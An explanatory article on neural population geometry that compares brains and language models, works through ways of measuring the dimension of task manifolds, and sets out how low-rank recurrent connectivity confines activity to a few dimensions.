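# Are task manifolds in neural networks low-dimensional, and what would that tell us about how the networks work?

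## Neural activity as points in a space

A task manifold is the set of activity patterns that a neural network visits while it performs a given task. The network may be a brain, whose units are neurons, or an artificial network, whose units are numbers computed from one another. Neuroscientists used to study neurons mostly one at a time. As their instruments improved, they turned to whole populations, and many reported that hundreds of neurons, each with a complicated firing pattern, jointly traced out a shape with only a few dimensions. Researchers who study AI models now report similar shapes. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) treat the two kinds of network together because both present the same difficulty of studying information held in the combined activity of very many units. Researchers disagree about how common low-dimensional activity is and how much it would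 explain.

### From three units to thousands

Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes. If three neurons fire at 10, 4 and 7 spikes per second, their joint activity can be represented as a single point with those coordinates, in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. When the rates change to 2, 8 and 5, the point moves. The list of values at one moment is called an activation vector, and the space is called activation space (neuroscientists often say "neural state space").

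In both of those moments the third neuron's rate is the average of the other two. If that always holds, so that *c* = (*a* + *b*)/2, the point stays on a tilted plane in the room, and two numbers are enough to locate it. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, also describes three neurons whose activity never leaves a plane. A flat slice through the origin, such as this plane or a line, is called a subspace. Real neurons are noisy, so their cloud of points would have some thickness around the plane. Analysts usually subtract each unit's average first so that the origin is in the middle of the cloud.

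The three-neuron example extends to any number of neurons. With a thousand, the vector has a thousand entries and nobody can picture the space, but the arithmetic of distances, angles and planes is the same. Current experiments work at about this scale. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a probe with 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank, of which the experimenter can switch on 384 at a time. One or several such probes can record from thousands of neurons at once in a macaque.

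A language model gives even longer vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. In the model documented in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the list has 4,096 entries and there are 48 layers, so each token yields 48 points, each in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers can also read all of these numbers exactly, for any input. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, count this full access as a main difference from the brain, where even the best recordings capture only a sample of the cells.

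### A ring through many dimensions

The task manifold for the sense of direction is among the best supported by evidence. Mammals and insects have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal faces a particular way. In a group of a hundred such cells, with preferred directions spread evenly around the compass, the north cells fire strongly when the animal faces north, the north-east and north-west cells fire moderately, and the south cells are nearly silent. As the animal turns, this bump of activity passes from cell to cell, and the point representing the group's activity moves through a hundred-dimensional space. After a full turn, the same cells are firing as at the start, so the point is back where it began and its path is a closed loop.

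That loop is a manifold, which is a set of points that may be curved but looks flat close up and can be described locally by a few coordinates. A short enough piece of the loop looks like a straight line, and one number, the angle, gives the position on the loop. The loop is the task manifold for tracking heading because the network's activity passes through these points as it does the task.

*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) uses the ring to distinguish two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the manifold, which is one for the ring. The embedding dimension, or linear dimension, is the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the manifold, which depends on how far the ring twists.

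The ring twists out of a plane when the cells are narrowly tuned. Suppose first that tuning is broad, and the firing rate of the cell with preferred direction θᵢ differs from its average in proportion to cos(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the heading. This equals cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ, so the population vector, measured from its average, is cos θ times one fixed pattern plus sin θ times another, and the ring lies in a plane. If each cell instead responds only near its preferred direction, describing its tuning takes additional waves, such as cos 2(θ − θᵢ) and cos 3(θ − θᵢ), and each wave adds two more fixed patterns. With five waves in total, the ring spans ten dimensions, although one angle still locates every point on it.

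Recordings support this picture. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reanalysed published recordings from two head-direction areas of foraging mice, using only the activation vectors and no information about where the mice were facing. The points formed a ring, meaning a one-dimensional structure in one piece with one hole. The ring appeared again in REM sleep, when the head-direction system is disengaged from the outside world and drifts through headings it generates itself, as *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes. So the ring can't simply be a copy of current sensory input. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) also recovered the correct cyclic order of seven cells from the shape of the point cloud, again without any record of the animal's heading.

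But this example is unusually clean, and Humphries doubts that any other neural system has an intrinsic dimension so well defined. A recording gives only a cloud of noisy points. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* that these points are a sample from which researchers infer the manifold. Many neuroscientists also use the word "manifold" loosely, for any low-dimensional structure, including flat subspaces.

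### Local, sparse and dense codes

A manifold describes the whole collection of points. Researchers can also take a single point and ask how many units are active in it.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) draws the classic contrast between local codes, in which each item has its own unit, and distributed codes, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Distributed codes range from sparse, with few units active at once, to dense, with around half active. The table shows eight units, each on (1) or off (0), coding four items in three ways.

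| Item | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1000 0000 | 1001 0000 | 1100 1001 |
| Gorilla | 0100 0000 | 0001 0100 | 1001 0011 |
| Onion | 0010 0000 | 0100 0010 | 0110 0110 |
| Leek | 0001 0000 | 0000 0011 | 0011 1100 |
| Units active per item | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Possible patterns with that many active | 8 | 28 | 70 |

The last row shows that spreading each item over several units makes room for more items. (If any number of units may be active, eight units allow 256 patterns.) It also helps the network generalise. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from the active chimpanzee units. This has no effect on gorillas in the local code, but in both distributed codes half of the chimpanzee units are also gorilla units, so part of what the network learned automatically applies to gorillas.

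When items share units, combinations of them can be hard to tell apart. In the dense code, chimpanzee and onion together activate seven of the eight units, all but the fourth. Gorilla and leek together activate all but the second. The two scenes have no item in common, yet their patterns differ in only two units, compared with four in both the local and sparse codes. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, regard sparse codes as a favourable compromise because they can represent far more items than local codes and suffer less interference than dense ones. Parts of the brain do seem to use sparse codes. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* cites estimates that less than 10% of cells are active in the rodent dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus.

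Sparsity and dimensionality are separate properties of a code, as the table shows. In each of the three columns, the four patterns together span a four-dimensional subspace, although the number of units active at one moment varies from one to four. A local code for eight items would fill all eight dimensions while using a single unit at a time.

### Sparseness depends on the axes

The table counts active units, which means that it measures activity along the axes that the units happen to provide. Other axes are possible. Consider this activation vector over eight units, where a negative number means activity below average:

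(3, 1, 3, 1, −1, −3, −1, −3)

Every unit is active, so the code is as dense as it can be across units. But the vector is also a weighted sum of two simple patterns, 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) plus 1 × (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). These patterns are perpendicular, and six more of the same kind complete a set of eight axes. Along these new axes, the vector's coordinates are (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). If each pattern stands for a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation, then the same code is sparse across feature directions.

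Foldiak and Endres make the general point that an invertible linear change of axes can greatly change a code's sparseness without changing what a linear readout could extract from it. Such a change leaves the dimension of a subspace the same, because a plane remains a plane however one turns the axes.

The distinction matters in biology. In the 1990s the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sums of small image patterns, with the constraint that each image use only a few of them strongly. The patterns that emerged resembled those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This resemblance doesn't establish that few of those cells are active at once. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) cite later evidence that activity there may be less sparse than people had thought,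 and they warn against treating sparse activity among neurons as the same thing as a sparse-coding scheme. Looking at individual neurons, or at individual units of a language model, can't settle whether a sparse description exists, because someone first has to find the right directions.

### Two questions and three views

Whether task manifolds are low-dimensional is a descriptive question about how many dimensions the activity occupies while the network does the task. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, Humphries and colleagues found that five to eight linear dimensions held 80% of the variance (the total spread of the activity) in the motor system during an escape gallop, which is about 5% of the number of neurons they recorded. The count would rise with a stricter threshold than 80%, and it also depends on how many neurons are recorded. According to *Strong and localized recurrence controls the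 dimensionality of neural activity*, dimension grows with the size of the population, but more slowly than the number of neurons, so it falls as a proportion of that number.

The explanatory question is whether finding those dimensions shows how the network does the task. Activity can be low-dimensional without revealing this. The needles on a car's dashboard, for example, move together along very few dimensions, but their movement doesn't show how the engine works. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the dimensions is a convenient tool for making sense of data, from a strong one, that it reveals the signals the circuit actually computes with. The same low-dimensional plot is compatible with both principles.

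Language models provide a good test because they have a ring too. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a model represents the days of the week on a circle and rotates it to work out which day falls five days after Friday. On a plot, this circle looks much like the head-direction ring, which has a state for every angle an animal can face. But the weekday circle works as seven separate states. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, pushed the model's internal state along the circle, its behaviour changed in steps and barely changed around seven points that lined up with the seven days. They looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days, such as the time of day or uncertainty about which day it was, and found nothing.

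There are three views on these questions. The first is that task activity is low-dimensional, because a task involves few variables and the network's connections drive activity along few directions. The second is that neural codes are high-dimensional, and that simple tasks and small recordings hide dimensions that carry information. The third is that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features from a very large set, and that these features may outnumber the network's units (superposition). Researchers try to recover the features with sparse autoencoders.

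Low-dimensional activity would make a network easier to interpret. If each axis of a space is divided into ten intervals, a two-dimensional space has 100 boxes, and a person could check what the network does in each one. A 4,096-dimensional space has 10 to the power of 4,096 boxes, and no experiment could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues see low dimension as a way to avoid this "curse of dimensionality" in brain recordings. Barrett and colleagues add that if the activity is low-dimensional and spread over many neurons, a modest sample of neurons is enough to decode it. The third view would also make interpretation easier, because although a person would have to compile a huge catalogue of features, they would need to read only a few entries at any one moment.

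## How dimension is measured

The head-direction ring with five waves had one intrinsic dimension and ten linear ones. Adding waves widens the gap. Take an angle θ and map it to the cosines and sines of its first ten multiples, all with the same amplitude:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 10θ, sin 10θ)

As θ goes once round the circle, this point traces a closed curve in a 20-dimensional space. The angle alone locates any point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The linear dimension is 20, because none of the twenty waves is a weighted sum of the others and so no lower-dimensional flat space contains the curve. If every angle is equally common, the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2. Every direction in the space then holds exactly 5% of the variance, so an analyst cannot drop a few directions as unimportant.

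Linear and nonlinear measures give different dimensions for this activity, and both are correct. Linear measures count the directions in which the activity varies and give about 20. Nonlinear measures use the distances between neighbouring points and give about 1.

### Counting directions

Most linear measures start from principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which the cloud of activation vectors spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to that one, and so on until there are as many directions as units. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of units varies together. The variance along each component is its eigenvalue, λ. For the three neurons whose activity stays on a plane, the third eigenvalue is zero.

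The analyst then has to turn a list of variances into one number. The most common way is to choose a percentage of the total variance and count the components needed to reach it. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) list 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% as typical choices in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*. For the ten-wave curve, it takes 16 components to reach 80% and 19 to reach 95%.

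The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If twenty variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 20, as it is for the curve. If the only nonzero variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2. The weaker direction has a tenth of the variance and adds about a fifth of a dimension rather than a full one, because squaring gives larger variances more weight.

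Parallel analysis tests whether a component is stronger than chance would produce. Even unrelated neurons show some correlation in a finite recording, so principal component analysis always finds some directions that look stronger than others. The analyst shuffles each neuron's values in time, independently of the other neurons, which preserves each neuron's range of activity but breaks the coordination between them. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps only the real components whose variance exceeds, say, 95% of the variances obtained from the shuffled data.

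Because parallel analysis tests for coordination between units, its result depends on how the activity is spread across them. If twenty neurons each carried one coordinate of the ten-wave curve, they would be uncorrelated, so shuffling would change nothing and the method would find almost no components. With a long enough recording, it would find 20 components if 200 neurons each carried a random mixture of the coordinates.

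### One set of variances, many answers

The threshold and the participation ratio give roughly the same dimension for the curve because its variances are all equal. In recordings, the variances often decrease gradually. Suppose that activity spreads along 1,000 perpendicular directions, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. The variances add up to about 7.49, and the ten largest add up to 2.93, or 39% of the total. Their squares, across all 1,000 directions, add up to about 1.64, so the participation ratio is 7.49²/1.64, or about 34.

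Parallel analysis gives a different estimate, 133 dimensions, if the directions are evenly mixed across 1,000 neurons and the recording is very long. Every shuffled component then has about the average variance, 0.0075, and parallel analysis counts the real components that exceed it.

| Way of counting | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Components for 50% of the variance | 24 |
| Participation ratio | 34 |
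| Parallel analysis (long recording, evenly mixed) | 133 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 224 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 473 |
| Components for 99% of the variance | 928 |
| Directions with any variance at all | 1,000 |

One researcher could call the activity low-dimensional because ten directions out of a thousand hold 39% of the variance and the effective dimension is 34. Another could call the same activity high-dimensional because it takes about 470 components to reach 90% of the variance. Neither would be mistaken. They disagree about whether the weak directions should count, which can't be settled by looking at the variances or collecting more data. The weakest direction has a thousandth of the variance of the strongest, but because variance is a squared quantity, the typical size of the activity along it is about a thirtieth as large.

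The choice of measure can change what a study concludes. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) tested whether language model layers with more dimensions better predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For Pythia-6.9B, the correlation between a layer's dimension and its predictive performance, averaged over the brain, was 0.86 when they measured dimension as the number of components needed to reach 99% of the variance. It was −0.05 when they used the participation ratio. In the three other models they tested, both measures gave correlations above 0.8.

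### Counting neighbours

Nonlinear measures work because a small enough piece of a manifold is nearly flat. In a flat space of *d* dimensions, the number of points within distance *r* of a given point grows as *r* to the power of *d*. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

To estimate the correlation dimension, the analyst calculates the fraction of all pairs of points that lie closer together than *r*, plots the logarithm of that fraction against the logarithm of *r*, and measures the slope where *r* is small. Grassberger and Procaccia introduced the method to study chaotic systems (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019, *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*).

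*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, a newer method that needs only two distances for each point. To derive its central formula, let *r*₁ be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour and *r*₂ the distance to its second-nearest, and suppose the density of points is constant over the small region containing both neighbours.

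1. The nearest neighbour lies inside the ball of radius *r*₂. Because the density is constant, it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball.
2. Dividing the radius of a *d*-dimensional ball by *m* divides its volume by *m*ᵈ. So the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within *r*₂/*m* is 1/*m*ᵈ.
3. If it does, the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ is greater than *m*. So the probability that μ exceeds *m* is *m*⁻ᵈ. This is a Pareto law with exponent *d*.
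4. It follows that the probability that log μ exceeds *s* is e⁻ᵈˢ. This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is 1/*d*.
5. The dimension is therefore one over the mean of log μ, taken over all the points.

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, the dimension is 20, and a typical point's second neighbour is only about 5% farther away than its first. On a one-dimensional curve, the mean log ratio is 1, and the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first. The final formula doesn't include the density, so the density may vary across the manifold, as long as it hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour.

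TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1 for the ten-wave curve if there are enough samples. With a thousand random angles, neighboring samples are about a third of a degree apart on average, while the fastest wave takes 36 degrees to complete a cycle. The curve is therefore almost straight between neighbors, however much it twists through the other dimensions.

Facco and colleagues estimate *d* by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the largest 10% because a few stray points with a very distant second neighbour can badly distort the estimate. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, they got 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they got 2.01 either way.

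Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (2004) applies the same reasoning to more neighbours. Each of a point's *k* − 1 nearest neighbours is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches the *k*th. The estimate at that point is therefore one over the average of log(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ), where *T*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*th neighbour. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, treat TwoNN as the special case where *k* is 2. Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but requires the density to be constant over a larger region.

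### Noise and the choice of scale

Noise is a serious problem for any method that relies on nearest neighbours. A slightly noisy sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance, but at distances smaller than the noise, the points spread out in every direction the noise does. Collecting more data makes this worse because it brings the nearest neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues simulated a plane of 50,000 points with a little noise in 20 directions. TwoNN gave the correct answer of 2 when they used about 1,000 points at a time, but the estimate rose as they used more.

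One recommended approach is to thin out the data and look for a range of sample sizes over which the dimension estimate stays level, but thinning discards most of the data. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) proposes GRIDE, which keeps all of the points and compares each point's distances to two more distant neighbours instead, usually the *n*th and 2*n*th nearest. The ratio of the two distances still follows a known probability distribution that depends on the dimension *d*, although finding the best-fitting value of *d* requires a numerical search.

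Denti and colleagues tested both remedies on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral whose true dimension is 1. TwoNN estimated 2.99 on the full data. After thinning to 50 points, it estimated 3.54, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.7. GRIDE's estimate fell from 3.01 when it compared the second and fourth neighbours to 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and to 0.997 with the 750th and 1,500th.

A reader couldn't tell from those three GRIDE figures alone which was right. Cheng and Antonello follow the usual advice, which is to choose a scale around which the estimate is stable, because very near neighbours reflect noise and very distant ones reflect the curvature of the manifold. In language models, the effect of scale also depends on the choice of text, because near neighbours may all be occurrences of the same word, as Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric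 Complexity in Language Model Representations*.

### Why high dimensions need so many points

The curse of dimensionality affects the measurement of dimension. Correlation dimension, maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE all need points to have close neighbours, so the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the dimension being measured. For example, if a ten-dimensional space is divided into boxes with ten intervals along each axis, putting one point in every box takes 10 billion points.

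With too few points, the nearest neighbours are so far away that a ball large enough to include them extends past the edge of the data. The number of neighbours within a distance *r* then grows more slowly than *r* to the power of *d*, so the estimate is too low. The distances to the nearest neighbours also become more alike as the dimension rises. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) note in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour, divided by the distance to its nearest, averages *d*/(*d* − 1). That is 1.053 in 20 dimensions and 1.010 in 100, so a small distortion in the distances can hide a large difference in dimension.

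Fadanni and colleagues show how large the underestimate can be, using simulated recordings based on firing rates from macaque motor cortex. The simulation spread activity with a known number of dimensions linearly over 96 channels. When the true dimension was 10, 20 or 40, the maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN gave about 10 or less every time. Parallel analysis did much better, because these data were flat. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from a ball and likewise found a shortfall that grew steeply with the true dimension.

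For this reason many papers call their estimates lower bounds. An estimate can safely be called a lower bound only if the data are clean, because noise raises it, as it did for the spiral. Researchers who can't trust the absolute number often compare layers of one network instead, but Schulte and Rügamer prove that such comparisons can't track the true dimension either.

The full correlation integral makes up for the shortage of close neighbours by using pairs at every distance. A hundred points make 4,950 pairs, but in a high-dimensional space hardly any are close together, so nearly all of them go unused when estimating the correlation dimension, which relies on close pairs. Erba and colleagues also assume that the points lie in a flat space and spread out equally in all directions from their average. They subtract the average and scale every point to unit length, which puts the points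 on a sphere. The fraction of pairs closer than *r* then follows an S-shaped curve with a known formula that depends on *d*, and the estimate is the value of *d* that best fits the data.

The curve depends on *d* because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero and has a variance of 1/*d*, so it typically differs from zero by about 0.22 in 20 dimensions and by 0.1 in 100. A sample of 100 points gives nearly five thousand pairs, which is plenty to estimate that spread. With 100 points from flat, cube-shaped data, Erba and colleagues found an error of about 1% that barely changed with dimension, in tests up to 1,000 dimensions.

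The full correlation integral assumes that data are flat, so applying it to a whole dataset overestimates the intrinsic dimension of anything curved. On the Swiss roll, which is two-dimensional, it gives 2.73. It behaves much like a linear measure because, for any centred data of unit length, the variance of the cosine between two random points is one over the participation ratio. On the ten-wave curve this variance is exactly 1/20, the same as for points spread evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions.

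Fadanni and colleagues therefore apply it to small neighbourhoods, which are nearly flat. They discard neighbourhoods whose centre of mass lies far from their points, which is a sign of curvature, and those that fit the formula badly. They then take the most common of the remaining estimates. This lowers the estimate for the Swiss roll to 2.04. For the simulated motor recordings with 20 and 40 dimensions, it gives about 17 and 29, which are still low but far better than 10. The missing dimensions had so little variance that they were hard to distinguish from noise.

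### The measures on a simple task

Fadanni and colleagues also tried the measures on a task manifold whose dimension they could predict. They trained a recurrent network, whose 256 units feed back into each other, to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. The network's activity starts at zero and moves out towards a ring of states, one for each direction. Its paths form the surface of a cone. Two numbers, the time since the start and the angle of the response, locate any point on that surface, so its intrinsic dimension should be about 2.

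Parallel analysis gave 7 because the cone bends through several extra directions. TwoNN gave 7.03 because of small-scale noise, and thinning the data lowered its estimate to 2.05. The two methods agreed on 7 by coincidence, since their errors had different causes. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave 3.34, and the local version of the full correlation integral gave 2.35.

By contrast, the participation ratio could fall below the intrinsic dimension. On this task it could be close to 1, because a single component, which roughly tracked time, accounted for most of the variance. The number of directions needed to contain the whole manifold is always at least as large as the intrinsic dimension, because a surface can't fit into a flat space with fewer dimensions than its own. The participation ratio and counts based on a variance threshold can be lower because they discount weak directions.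 Across decision-making tasks, Fadanni and colleagues found no correlation between the participation ratio and their local estimate.

In the table, "too high" and "too low" mean relative to the intrinsic dimension.

| Measure | What it counts | What it assumes | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance threshold | Components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance | Directions beyond the threshold don't matter | Too high for curved or noisy data; too low if weak directions carry information |
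| Participation ratio | Effective number of equally strong directions | Variance measures importance | Too high for curved data; too low if a few directions dominate |
| Parallel analysis | Components stronger than chance correlation would produce | Real structure appears as correlation between units | Too high for curved data; misses weak or already uncorrelated directions |
| Correlation dimension | Growth in the number of close pairs with distance | Many pairs at very short distances | Too low above about 10 dimensions; too high if noise dominates short distances |
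| Maximum likelihood | Relative distances to the *k* nearest neighbours | Constant density out to the *k*th neighbour | Too low in high dimensions; can be too high with noise or uneven density |
| TwoNN | Ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's | Constant density out to the second neighbour | Too low in high dimensions; too high with small-scale noise |
| GRIDE | Ratio of distances to two farther neighbours | Constant density out to the farther neighbour | Too low in high dimensions; too high from noise at small scales or curvature at large ones |
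| Full correlation integral | Distances between all pairs | Flat data, spread equally in all directions | Too high for curved data unless applied locally; too low if many directions are weak |

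## The case that low-rank connectivity produces low-dimensional task activity

Neuroscientists who regard task activity as low-dimensional usually attribute this to the connections between neurons. If those connections can push the population in only a few directions, its activity will stay near those directions, however many neurons there are. This can be proved algebraically for a model network that meets certain conditions. Showing that a brain meets them is harder, and the best-known experiment on the subject has more than one explanation.

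### Complicated neurons in simple populations

The view grew out of a puzzle in recordings from motor and prefrontal cortex. According to *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017), the population as a whole follows low-dimensional dynamics, but single neurons respond to complex mixtures of task variables.

Valerio Mante and colleagues published an influential example from prefrontal cortex in 2013. Monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. Single cells responded to combinations of colour, motion, cue and choice, which made them hard to interpret individually. The activity of the whole population followed a much more orderly path, which could be plotted with a few well-chosen axes.

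Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded 85 to 91 units at a time in motor cortex and estimated that their shared activity had about ten dimensions. Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, cite later evidence from Juan Gallego and colleagues that activity during several wrist and reach-to-grasp movements may lie in the same manifold, and that this manifold may persist over long periods. If different movements keep using the same few dimensions, some property of the circuit probably confines activity to them.

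### One direction and one variable

The usual model is a recurrent network of *N* units. Unit *i* has an activity *x*ᵢ, which is the total input it has built up, and a firing rate φ(*x*ᵢ), where φ is an S-shaped function that levels off at high and low values. Without input, the activity decays to zero with a time constant τ. The unit also receives the firing rates of the other units, multiplied by connection weights *W*ᵢⱼ, and an external input *I*ᵢ:

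τ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ φ(*x*ⱼ) + *I*ᵢ

With a thousand units, there are a million weights. The simplest low-rank network builds all of them from two lists of a thousand numbers, *m* and *n*:

*W*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ/*N*, or in matrix form *W* = *m n*ᵀ/*N*

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of *m*, so its rank is one. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic derive the consequences, as does *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*.

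1. The recurrent input to unit *i* is the sum over *j* of *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼφ(*x*ⱼ)/*N*. Since *m*ᵢ is the same in every term, the input equals *m*ᵢ times the average of *n*ⱼφ(*x*ⱼ) over all units.
2. That average is a single number shared by the whole network. If *m* is (2, 1, −1, 0) in a network of four units, the first unit always receives twice as much recurrent input as the second, the third receives the opposite of the second, and the fourth receives none. The connections can strengthen, weaken or reverse this pattern, but they can't change its proportions. They can therefore push the activity only along *m*.
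3. With no external input, nothing sustains activity in any other direction, and it dies away with time constant τ. What remains is *x* = κ*m*, where the number κ (kappa) gives the position along *m*.
4. Substituting κ*m* for *x* in the original equation leaves an equation for κ alone:

τ dκ/d*t* = −κ + (1/*N*) Σⱼ *n*ⱼ φ(κ*m*ⱼ)

One equation has replaced a thousand, and it is easiest to solve if the firing rate simply equals the activity, so that φ(*x*) = *x*. The last term then becomes κ times *n*ᵀ*m*/*N*. This is the overlap between the two lists, meaning the average product of their matching entries. The equation becomes

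τ dκ/d*t* = −(1 − overlap) κ

so κ decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − overlap). If τ is 100 milliseconds and the overlap is 0.9, the new time constant is 100/0.1, or 1,000 milliseconds. One second after a brief input has moved the activity along *m*, 37% of the displacement remains. Without the recurrent connections, less than 0.005% would remain. The network therefore has a short-term memory, although each of its units forgets within a fraction of a second.

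This memory depends on the exact overlap. At 0.95, the time constant is two seconds. At 1, κ doesn't decay, and above 1 it grows. In a network with an S-shaped φ, the growth stops once the firing rates level off. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that the activity then settles into one of two stable states on opposite sides of zero. A network could use these states to remember which of two options it chose.

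An external input that reaches the units in a fixed pattern *I* adds the direction *I* to the activity. To the extent that *I* overlaps with *n*, the input also changes κ. So *n* determines which inputs engage the recurrent connections, which then push the activity along *m*.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated 3,500 units responding to one such input and found that the two strongest principal components lay in the plane of *m* and *I*. Some units became more active, some became less active, and some went through several phases, because each unit combined the same two variables in its own proportions, *m*ᵢ and *I*ᵢ. The cortical recordings also showed varied units and low-dimensional population activity, but in this network every connection is known.

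### Higher rank and random connections

A richer network adds more outer products, each with its own *m* and *n*. With *R* of them, the activity in the absence of input is a weighted sum of *R* fixed patterns:

*x* = κ₁*m*⁽¹⁾ + κ₂*m*⁽²⁾ + … + κ*ᴿm*⁽*ᴿ*⁾

*Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* uses this form, in which the variables κ affect one another's rates of change. Each external input adds at most one dimension, so a rank-two network with three inputs has activity in at most five dimensions, however many units it has.

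Rank two is enough to produce the head-direction ring. Suppose the connection between cells i and j is proportional to cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θᵢ and θⱼ are their preferred directions, so that cells with similar preferred directions excite each other and cells with opposite ones inhibit each other. This equals cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ, a sum of two outer products. The variables κ₁ and κ₂ are then coordinates in a plane. Because the connections are equivalent for every heading, the network has a circle of stable states in that plane, instead of two isolated ones, when the connections are strong enough.

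The limit on dimension applies to *x*, the total input to each unit. Electrodes record spikes, which depend on φ(*x*), and the nonlinear function φ bends a flat plane of inputs into a curved surface. The firing rates of a rank-two network can therefore have a linear dimension well above two, even though two numbers still specify them. Counting principal components would overestimate the rank of the connections, even in a noiseless recording.

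Low rank restricts a network less than one might expect. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) divides the units into populations, each with its own statistical relationship between the entries of *m*, *n* and *I*. With enough populations, a rank-*R* network can approximate any dynamical system with *R* variables. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed networks by hand for four tasks of increasing difficulty, and rank two was enough for the hardest, a version of the task Mante's monkeys performed. The network in *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* solved its task with rank one.

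Cortical connections are less regular than this, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic add random weights to the structured ones. On their own, weak random weights let the activity die out, and strong ones produce chaotic fluctuations in all *N* dimensions. When the random and structured parts are comparable in strength, the average activity still lies along *m*, but fluctuations spread across the other directions. If the random part is much stronger, κ falls to zero and the low-dimensional structure disappears. The theory therefore predicts low-dimensional activity only where the structured connections are strong enough relative to the random ones.

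Low-rank connections with few inputs guarantee that *x* is low-dimensional, but low-dimensional activity doesn't imply low-rank connections. For example, a stable linear network with full-rank weights and two slowly changing inputs settles at each moment at a point that depends only on the current inputs, so its activity lies in a plane. Its recorded activity could look just like that of a low-rank network.

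### Two versions of the cleaner manifold

*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* recommends low-rank networks partly because their dynamics unfold in a small subspace that is easier to plot and interpret. A task manifold should look cleaner in that subspace than in the full activation space. This claim can be causal, meaning that the weights generate the manifold, or analytic, meaning that projecting the data onto a subspace hides everything outside it.

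*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* supports the causal version with equations that divide the activity of a rank-two network into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part only decays and picks up noise, because the recurrent weights contribute nothing to it. A plot of the activity inside the subspace therefore shows everything the recurrent connections produce.

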